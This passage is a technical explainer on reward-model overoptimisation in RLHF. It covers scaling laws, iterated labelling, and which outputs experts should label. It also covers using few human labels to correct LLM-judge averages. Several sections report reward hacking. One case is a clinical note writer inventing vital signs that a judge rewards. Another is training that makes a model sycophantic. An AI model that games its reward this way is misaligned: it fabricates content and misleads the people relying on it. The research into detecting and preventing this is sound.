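The constant a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and c reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

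Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the target plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking high scores then partly means picking lucky noise, so for each extra point of proxy score the target rises on average by only

variance of target/(variance of target + variance of noise).

This is less than one point but never negative. For the target to fall, the proxy's error must grow as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than anyone wants.

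In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on the training settings. Another remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Anthropic was doing this by 2022, and Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023.

### What a constant correction does to training

A bias update to a reward model has no effect on training, and the formula for the best policy shows why. Training maximises

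average f − (1/β) × KL,

where f is the reward model's score and 1/β is the price of moving away from the starting policy π. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the policy that maximises this objective. For each answer to a given prompt, its probability is

π_f = π × exp(β·f)/Z,

where Z is the total of π × exp(β·f) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any policy q, the objective equals (log Z − KL from q to π_f)/β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of q is π_f.

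Adding a constant b to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies each term π × exp(β·f) by exp(β·b). It multiplies Z by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The invented example below has three possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | True value | Starting probability | After training on true values | Every score 3 too high | Only C's score 3 too high |
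|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 24% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 59% |
| Average true value | | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Overrating every answer by three points does no harm, but overrating only C by three points leaves the policy worse than before training, even though its average proxy score rises from 0.6 to 2.0. The error multiplies C's odds against either other answer by e³, or about 20. With β = 2 it would multiply them by about 400, so the same error does more damage when training optimizes the proxy more strongly.

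The constant b cancels even if training stops before reaching the optimum. Adding b changes the objective by the same amount for every policy, so it never changes which adjustment looks best. Some algorithms remove the constant explicitly. RLOO, for example, subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt.

A constant error matters when someone compares a score with a fixed number. If a developer stops training once the average score reaches 5, or discards answers that score below 3, a reward model that scores everything one point too high will end training too early or let through some answers that should have been discarded. The same problem affects comparisons between successive reward models, since each has its own arbitrary zero. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

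Multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves their order unchanged but is equivalent to changing β, so the policy moves further from its starting point or stays closer to it. New labels can change which answers training favours only if they change the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

### Four rounds of labelling

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling on AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions with separate portions for each stage of RLHF. The simulated labeller was a gold model with 7 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had used the same model in that role. The policy had 410 million parameters. Most of the reward models had 70 million, and some had 160 million.

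Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. A new reward model learned from these labels, with or without those from earlier rounds.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very small KL penalty.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. One configuration had only four because they ran short of computing power. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

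Repeated labelling helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the same point each round, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at large divergences, whichever labels the reward model learned from. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

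Keeping all past labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 labels did much worse, and a mixture of old and new labels with the same total was only slightly better than the newest alone. So most of the advantage probably came from having more labels, which numbered 4,000 by the fourth round when all were kept. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, though with different models and data.

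A plant can't always keep old samples this way, because they go out of date as the process drifts. A preference label depends on the two answers and the standard for judging them, and the gold model's standard never changed. If a company revises its labelling instructions or its users come to want something different, some of its old labels will become wrong, and this experiment can't show how much that would matter.

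Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling their labels. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters gave no clear gain over using the newest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. Ensembles had looked better in single-round experiments. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels and found that taking the lowest score, with a small KL penalty, prevented overoptimisation.

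The remaining choice was where to start the policy in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimised in the second round did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its answers had become less varied, which left little for further training to select from. A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing parameters. Performance then improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

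Restarting discards the policy but keeps the labels, so it takes computing time but no extra human work. Operators of a distillation column can't return it to last month's condition after a bad week, so they have to correct a fault from the plant's current state.

### Why the gains levelled off

For most methods the improvement slowed after about three rounds. Gao and colleagues had derived a more optimistic prediction from their reinforcement learning curve. They assumed that a and c stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d, the gold score is then

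d(a − c·log d + c·log k).

Under this formula, k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would gain k times as much as one round. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula must fail for large k. The experiment that continued from the previous policy came closest to their assumptions, and it did worst. However, Wolf and colleagues did not stop each round at its peak, so their runs do not cleanly test the prediction.

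The number of labels is a better explanation. Aouad and colleagues varied it from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, if a reward model goes from 1,000 labels to 4,000, the second thousand brings about 51% of the total improvement, the third 29% and the fourth 20%. A curve in log M fitted their smallest model almost as well and gives nearly the same shares.

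This can't be the whole explanation, because methods that used only 1,000 labels per round levelled off too. Aouad and colleagues also took all their comparisons from one unchanged model and, instead of training a policy, selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt.

Further rounds may not converge to a reliable reward model. Wolf and colleagues discuss performative stability. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, then refitting it to that policy's answers, gives the same reward model again. One theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. RLHF generally fails this requirement. Wolf and colleagues use a KL penalty of 0.0001, which corresponds to β = 10,000. At that value, a score difference of 0.001 would multiply the odds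 between two answers by about 22,000 if training ran to its optimum.

Average scores also hid some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale, so that a constant difference between them could not affect the result, and then compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

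All these results come from very small models and a simulated labeller. The gold model applies one fixed standard, whereas human labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Noise alone may not change the pattern. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, the gains still followed their rule, though less closely. But the gold model is a learned approximation to human preferences and may make some of the same errors as the proxies. Gao and colleagues also point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, and their set-up does not include this error.

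### Reward-model accuracy and the resulting policy

Before each training run, a developer must decide whether the new reward model is good enough. The usual test is accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between accuracy on such a test and the quality of the resulting policy.

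A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its best-of-n results fairly well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, and very poor reward models gave poor results. But reward models with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different starting model and often failed to improve the policy.

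One reason, found by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that scales as the variance of the scores to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

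They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a larger reward model as the target. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of labels, some comparing the policy's own answers and the rest comparing answers from an existing public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Score variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
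|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of labels on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them deliberately unusual, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy is not always negatively related to progress. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the gold score levels off sooner with an inaccurate proxy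 and may then fall.

The five ordinary proxies are more informative for developers deciding which answers to label. A test on the public dataset would rank first the proxy trained with no labels on the policy's answers, yet that proxy was the least accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation. As with consistency in a distillation column, a test on stored data can favour the wrong estimator for use in the control loop. Labelling the policy's answers makes the reward model more accurate on the answers it will score in training, even if its benchmark score falls.

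They also found that the best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate of four public reward models gave the widest spread of scores for every policy they tried, and it produced the largest rise in proxy score without a matching rise in gold score.

Checking how a reward model makes its choices may reveal faults that its accuracy doesn't show. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even if accuracy mattered a lot.

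### Following the policy without new labels

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the reward model's error "decision-dependent" because training changes which answers the reward model scores. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and trains the policy to allow for the reward model's errors. For every set of scores within a certain distance of the reward model's own, they calculate how far a policy falls short of the best policy for those scores. They then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

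In their test, the gold score peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard training algorithm, and 1.27 for GRPO, a common alternative. A more pessimistic method, which maximised the policy's worst possible score, reached only 0.79, so too much caution lowered the gold score more than the overoptimisation it was meant to prevent.

Another approach is to detect when the policy has moved into unfamiliar territory. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model whose internal representation of an answer keeps mainly what is relevant to preferences. Answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in that representation compared with the starting policy's answers. Developers can use a rising share of outliers as a signal to stop training, much as a plant can use EPA's operating envelope to check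 whether its emission monitor is still valid. But the share of outliers doesn't provide the correct score for the unfamiliar answers.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. They feed it the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy learns, and retrain only a small part of it to limit computation. For each prompt, they train the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Adding this method to RLOO raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

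The method needs no new human labels, which is also its main weakness. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will often pick a long answer as the winner and then learn to prefer it more strongly. A refinery that recalibrated a soft sensor against the sensor's own readings would have the same problem. The benchmark gains suggest that the policy's activations contain useful information, but only a new measurement of the target can show that the reward model has ranked two answers in the wrong order.

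## A clinical note writer: choosing which outputs experts should label

New labels can correct a judge only if they include some outputs that it scores wrongly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs experts should label when they have time for only a few.

The main example is a language model that turns the transcript of a medical appointment into a clinical note. Physicians can't review thousands of notes during training, so an LLM judge scores each note for completeness. The judge awards points for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure and heart rate, even if the model made them up. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look normal, but the note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings. The judge gives this note 18 out of 18.

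Before training, only 1 in 64 notes contained three or more invented numbers, so comparing the judge with experts on typical notes could easily miss the problem.

### How random checks miss rare errors

If an error affects a fraction p of outputs, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of outputs with the error | Missed by 8 labels | Missed by 100 labels | Labels needed for a 95% chance of including one |
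|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1.6% | 88% | 20% | 186 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3/p, so an error that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many labels.

Training can make a rare error common, because it multiplies the odds of an overrated output by a factor that grows exponentially with the overrating. Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are faulty and that the judge scores them one point higher than the rest, which all score the same. With β = 10, training raises the faulty share to 96%. If experts had labeled 100 random outputs before training, there is about a 90% chance that none of the faulty ones would have been included.

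In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trace overoptimisation to errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which the starting model rarely produces. They address this by writing better grading criteria based on comparisons of excellent and varied answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead look for the best way to use a fixed number of expert labels.

### Coverage and recalibration error

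Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from some probability distribution ρ, and have experts score them.
2. Use those scores to correct the judge.
3. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

The question is which ρ to use. Let h be the experts' scores and r the corrected judge's. The regret is how far the final policy falls short of the one that training on h would have produced, after subtracting the KL penalty from both. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

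regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × recalibration error.

The recalibration error is the variance of h − r over outputs drawn from ρ. It is a variance because a constant error has no effect on training.

The coverage factor compares how often a trained policy writes each output with how often ρ selects it for experts to label. It is the largest ratio, across all outputs, of the first probability to the second. If the policy writes some output 40% of the time and ρ selects it 1% of the time, the factor is at least 40. An error on that output would barely affect the recalibration error but could do great damage after training.

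The proof uses a series of policies trained on mixtures of r and h, from all r to all h. The regret is β times a weighted sum of the variances of h − r under these policies, with weights that add up to ½. The coverage factor is the smallest C for which no policy in the series gives any output more than C times that output's probability under ρ. Each variance is therefore at most C times the variance under ρ.

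### The envelope distribution

Nobody knows h until the experts have scored the outputs, so the coverage factor can't be calculated in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every set of scores within a certain distance of the judge's. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any of those sets could give it. They then divide these probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, which gives the envelope distribution.

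This distribution minimizes the worst-case coverage factor, which is the largest ratio of an output's highest probability to its probability under ρ. Raising ρ for one output means lowering it for another, so the best choice makes the ratio the same for every output, as the envelope does.

The highest probability has a simple formula. If s is an output's probability under a policy trained on the uncorrected judge, its highest odds are

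s/(1 − s) × exp(β·σ).

Here σ is the most by which the judge could be underrating that output relative to the others. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of at most M, and its errors on any two outputs differ by at most S, then σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

We can see the effect in the earlier example with three answers, where β was 1 and the judge overrated answer C by three points. Suppose S = 3 and M is too large to matter.

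| Answer | Starting policy | Policy trained on the judge | Highest possible probability | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 18% | 81% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 86% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 59% | 97% | 37% |
| Worst-case coverage factor | 9.7 | 4.6 | – | 2.6 |

Most labels would go to A if experts labeled the starting policy's answers, and to C if they labeled the trained policy's answers. The envelope divides the labels almost equally among all three, because any of them could dominate if the judge were wrong in a particular way.

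Developers can draw from the envelope by rejection sampling. They first train a policy on the uncorrected judge, then generate outputs from the policy and keep each one at random, with a higher chance of keeping outputs it rarely produces. In the example, they would keep 23% of the A answers, 18% of the Bs and 8% of the Cs, or about one answer in eight overall. Experts see only the kept answers, so the discarded ones use computing time but no expert time.

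Rejection sampling can still take too much computing to be practical. In some of the paper's simulations, with β = 2 and S between 7 and 9, it would need between 240,000 and 13 million outputs for each one kept. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for unusual outputs, which in theory produces the envelope directly. This worked in small simulations, but nobody has yet shown it working at scale with a language model.

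The theory has two other weaknesses. First, the recalibration error also depends on ρ, so the envelope may not minimise the product of the two factors. It does minimise a looser bound that sets the recalibration error to its largest possible value. Second, the proof assumes that h and r lie within the chosen distance, M, of the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. They suggest setting M to the typical disagreement between experts and the judge on the trained policy's outputs, but estimating that requires some expert labels.

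### One good output and many bad ones

A toy model shows how many labels the choice of ρ can save. It has one good output, which both the experts and the judge score 0, and K bad ones. Experts score each bad output −1, but the judge gives it a positive score γ. The starting model produces a bad output with probability ε, and all bad outputs are equally likely. Each label corrects the judge's score for only one output.

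With K = 100, ε = 1% and γ = 1, the judge overrates the starting model's outputs by only 0.02 points on average. But if training uses β = 10, a single uncorrected bad output will make up 69% of what the trained policy writes, even if experts have labelled the other 99.

The experts therefore have to find every bad output. If each draw has probability q of producing any particular one, finding all K takes an average of

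(1/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) draws.

With ordinary sampling, q is 0.01%, so it takes about 52,000 draws on average. If M and S are large enough, the envelope gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), or about 0.5%, and the average falls to 1,050 draws or fewer. No fixed distribution could bring the average below about 520. In general, ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many draws as the best method, while the number the envelope needs is within a small constant factor of the best method's.

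The model has only one harmless output, which favours the envelope. Before anyone labels them, harmless rare outputs look the same as harmful ones, so the envelope spreads labels over both. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated sets of 5, 9 or 17 outputs, each containing four bad outputs that were equally overrated. With 5 outputs, 16 labels gave the envelope a clear advantage over ordinary sampling. With 17 outputs, it needed more labels to gain any advantage. A language model can write an enormous number of harmless but unusual notes, so the method can work there only if each label corrects the judge's scores for many outputs.

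### Eight labelled notes

In the clinical experiment, each label could do so because the experimenters used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote the notes, and a judge model with 8 billion scored them on nine elements, such as vital signs, test results and treatment plan. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rated eight notes in place of the physicians, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used those ratings to revise the judge's scoring instructions.

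Dandapanthula and colleagues revised some judges using eight notes by the original model, and others using eight notes picked by rejection sampling from the outputs of a model trained on the uncorrected judge. They then trained the note writer against each revised judge, repeated everything with three random seeds, and evaluated 192 notes at each stage of training.

| Training updates | Three or more invented vital signs, ordinary | Same, envelope | Quality, ordinary | Quality, envelope |
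|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The methods looked equally good after 32 updates, and the difference appeared only with more training. The original judge's average score kept rising in both groups. It was highest, at 0.875 compared with 0.852, for the notes with the most invented readings.

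The direction of the result is more certain than its size. One seed produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes in the ordinary group at 128 updates, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. Envelope sampling prevented damage but did not measurably improve the notes, since 0.658 is well within the margin of error of the untrained model's 0.651.

Ordinary sampling sometimes revealed at least part of the problem. With one seed, the instructions written from ordinary notes warned against inventing individual readings when the doctor had said only that the vital signs were normal, and they limited or reduced the score for doing so. The instructions written from envelope notes set the vital-signs score to zero. The advantage of the envelope notes in that case was a harsher penalty, perhaps because the editor had seen worse examples.

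An earlier version of the experiment, with larger models and a single seed, gave a similar result. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. With ordinary labels the share was 17.4%, and with envelope labels it was 0.2%. But the reference model, Claude Opus 4.8, still found substantive fabrication in 65% of the envelope group's notes, down from 72% before training.

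In both versions, language models provided the reference ratings and rewrote the judge's instructions. Opus did both in the earlier version, and GPT-5.6 models did both in the later one. A mistake shared across the two roles would go uncorrected and would not show up in the results. This matters more for subtle faults, such as a wrong emphasis in the diagnosis, than for invented readings, which are relatively easy to check against a transcript.

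### Sycophancy with two possible answers

The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A user asked a trivia question and suggested a wrong answer, and the model could give only that answer or the correct one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. Because each question had two possible outputs, they could calculate the effect of training exactly instead of running the training.

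The model's error rate was 3.1% before training and 37.7% after training on the uncorrected judge with β = 4. It was still 33.5% after 256 ordinary labels, but only 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

Arithmetic explains most of this. Each of the 58 questions had one wrong answer to find. At a rate of 3.1%, 256 ordinary draws include about eight wrong answers. The envelope produced the wrong answer half the time, so after four or five draws per question, about one in twenty of the wrong answers had not turned up.

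Covering all 116 answers took an average of 450 draws with the envelope and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling. These figures overstate the saving in expert time because experts needn't label the same answer twice. With 58 different answers labelled, the error was 19.4% with the envelope and 36.9% with ordinary sampling. With all 116 labelled, the two methods gave the same result. Anyone who knew that each question had only two answers could also have labelled every answer once, without drawing at random.

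More intense training also needs more labels. With β = 8 and 64 envelope draws, the error was still 47%, compared with 90% for the uncorrected judge.

### Labelling what the judge-trained model writes

A simpler way to find overrated outputs is to train on the uncorrected judge and label whatever the resulting policy writes. This amounts to one round of iterated RLHF. In the clinical experiment it worked at least as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary sampling. The notes also averaged about one fewer unsupported claim than the envelope's.

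The two methods were almost the same here. The experimenters had set the rejection sampler to keep about 80% of the notes, and 17 of the 24 notes it selected across the three seeds were also in the other sample. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling a trained model's outputs rather than from the envelope's extra weight on unusual ones.

That weight matters when a judge overrates several faults by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The envelope found all four, but the trained policy concentrated on the first, so labels on the policy's outputs corrected only that fault and left the other three for later training to exploit.

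Labels on a trained policy's outputs can also miss the opposite error, in which the judge underrates good answers. Training makes the policy stop writing those answers, so they no longer appear in the sample. Ordinary sampling from the starting model would find this error easily. The envelope can find both kinds of error, but it needs enough labels to cover them.

### Uncertainty and the value of a label

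Active learning, an older and broader field, uses the model being trained to help choose which examples people label. A common rule is to pick the examples the model is least certain about. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to decide which pairs of answers to send from a reward model to an LLM judge that takes more compute to run. The reward model was wrong more often on pairs it was uncertain about, and sending those pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random.

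Reward models' scores may differ only by a constant, which doesn't change how answers rank, so Xu and colleagues measured uncertainty about the difference between two answers' scores. They also separated close calls, on which people would disagree, from pairs unlike anything in the training data. A better judge helps mainly with the unfamiliar pairs.

Uncertainty is still a poor guide to errors that a judge makes with confidence, and it doesn't show whether correcting an error would change the policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) combines uncertainty with how much a label might affect the policy, in a method called SURE. It labels situations where the reward is uncertain and from which the learner can reach others that look valuable.

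In a small artificial problem, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance possible with every label, while random selection needed 132. In a large simulated maze, choosing by uncertainty alone took about 19 times as many labels as SURE. In a simulated running task, choosing by reachability alone took about six times as many. None of these tests used language models. They used fixed collections of past experience, so the outputs available for labelling didn't change as the policy learned.

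Results with language models are mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of answers from 30 models, favouring pairs that seemed likely to differ greatly in quality. Their datasets gave results as good as or better than those of standard methods, with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers another selection rule, with a mathematical guarantee on how many comparisons it needs.

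By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from using a selection rule when a policy was learning from comparisons of its own current answers. The rule chose prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then pairs of answers whose implied scores were furthest apart. It did no better than random selection on win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it prevented some collapses in the weakest model. The study tested only one rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

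The studies may disagree because they used different pools of answers. Thirty models produce answers of very different quality, so some pairs are far more useful than others. A single policy's answers are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair of them is informative. Neither study tested the search for rare faults that a judge overrates, where random selection does worst. AI systems provided the labels in both studies. If a physician's time were the main expense, 20 times the computing could be worthwhile, but only for a rule that reduced the number of labels needed.

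Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, estimated the value of a label more directly. They trained models on mathematics questions, with correct answers for only 20% of them. For the rest, they used the model's own most common answer as the reference, even when it was wrong. Their method, CARE, predicts which of these substitutes are unreliable and how much the correct answer would change the training signal. It obtains correct answers where that change would be largest, keeps the most reliable substitutes and discards the other questions.

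On a model with 4 billion parameters, CARE reached an average score of 37.1, compared with 41.1 when every question had a correct answer. Choosing the 20% at random gave 32.2, hardly better than the 32.0 from using no correct answers. However, much of CARE's advantage came from discarding bad substitutes. A rival method chose labels using the true size of each change, which CARE could only predict, but it kept the bad substitutes and scored 35.0.

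Another option is to get more out of randomly chosen labels. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used correct rewards for a random 20% of outputs and predicted the rest from similar questions and answers. Its two main models reached about 97% of the performance they had with every label, but the larger one reached 96% when trained on the random 20% alone. The labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same datasets. Spreading labels to similar outputs is unlikely to reveal a fault that none of the labelled outputs contains.

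### Sampling on a laboratory timetable

A refinery laboratory that tests a product every eight hours samples whatever the column is making at the time. This works reasonably well when a controller holds the column near a setpoint, because the samples come from the conditions in which the plant uses the estimate, and regular intervals help staff notice drift. Training, however, keeps moving a policy away from the outputs that experts have labelled.

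Refinery engineers also have less freedom than AI developers to look for errors in advance. To test a soft sensor under unusual conditions, they have to run the column under those conditions and may spoil some product. A developer can train a policy on a faulty judge and generate thousands of bad notes without showing any of them to a patient.

EPA's initial test for emission monitors uses three different loads, so it covers conditions in which the plant may seldom run. This makes it closer to envelope sampling than a laboratory's timetable is. EPA's operating envelope is unrelated to the envelope distribution, despite the similar name.

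Unlike all the selective rules, a fixed timetable doesn't depend on a guess about where the estimate is wrong, so it can reveal a fault that neither the judge nor its developers predicted, provided the fault is common enough. Developers also need some randomly chosen labels to estimate average quality, because a sample chosen to contain errors would make the policy look worse than it is.

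## LLM judges as measuring instruments: correcting average scores with few human labels

Suppose a company wants to report the average quality of its model's answers. An LLM judge has scored 100,000 answers, and people have time to score 200. The company doesn't train on the judge's scores, so the answers don't drift towards whatever the judge overrates. But a constant error in the scores, which would cancel out in training, shifts the reported average by the same amount, and having the judge score more answers won't remove it.

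### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this bias with a small random sample of human scores. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula for an average:

estimate = (average judge score on N unlabelled answers) + (average of human score minus judge score on n labelled answers).

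If the judge averages 3.4 on the unlabelled answers, and people score the labelled ones 0.3 points higher than the judge does, the estimate is 3.7.

The labelled answers must be a random sample from the same pool as the others. Write Y for the human score and f for the judge's. The first term then has expected value E[f] and the second E[Y] − E[f]. Their expected values add up to E[Y], the average human score, however inaccurate the judge is.

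A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If N is very large, the estimate's variance is close to Var(Y − f)/n. When human and judge scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, Var(Y − f) is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is greater than σ² if ρ is below ½. With such a judge, the company would get a more precise estimate by averaging the 200 human scores alone.

A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

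estimate = average human score + λ × (average judge score on unlabelled answers − average judge score on labelled answers).

The bracket shows whether the labelled sample happened to be unusual. If the judge scores the labelled answers higher than the rest, people probably received a better batch than usual, and a positive λ lowers their average to allow for it. Over repeated random samples the bracket averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. A weight of 1 gives the basic formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the human average alone. The best weight is

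λ = Cov(Y, f)/[(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

and the variance is then

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)].

Even a judge whose scores fall as human scores rise can help, because λ can be negative.

### What a judge is worth in labels

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, this is n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. With 200 labels and a correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size is about 392. The table shows other values, and its last column assumes that human scores have a standard deviation of one point.

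| Correlation between judge and human scores | Effective labels, 1,000 unlabelled answers | Effective labels, unlimited unlabelled answers | 95% margin of error, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | ±0.14 |
| 0.3 | 216 | 220 | ±0.13 |
| 0.5 | 253 | 267 | ±0.12 |
| 0.7 | 338 | 392 | ±0.10 |
| 0.9 | 615 | 1,053 | ±0.06 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a mediocre judge helps very little. A good judge also needs many unlabelled answers. In a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 500 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items at a correlation of 0.9 gave the same precision as about 1,100 labels alone. The formula gives 1,087, and unlimited unlabelled items would have raised this to about 2,600. Their 90% confidence intervals were wider with a poor judge, but still contained the true value about 90% of the time at every correlation they tried.

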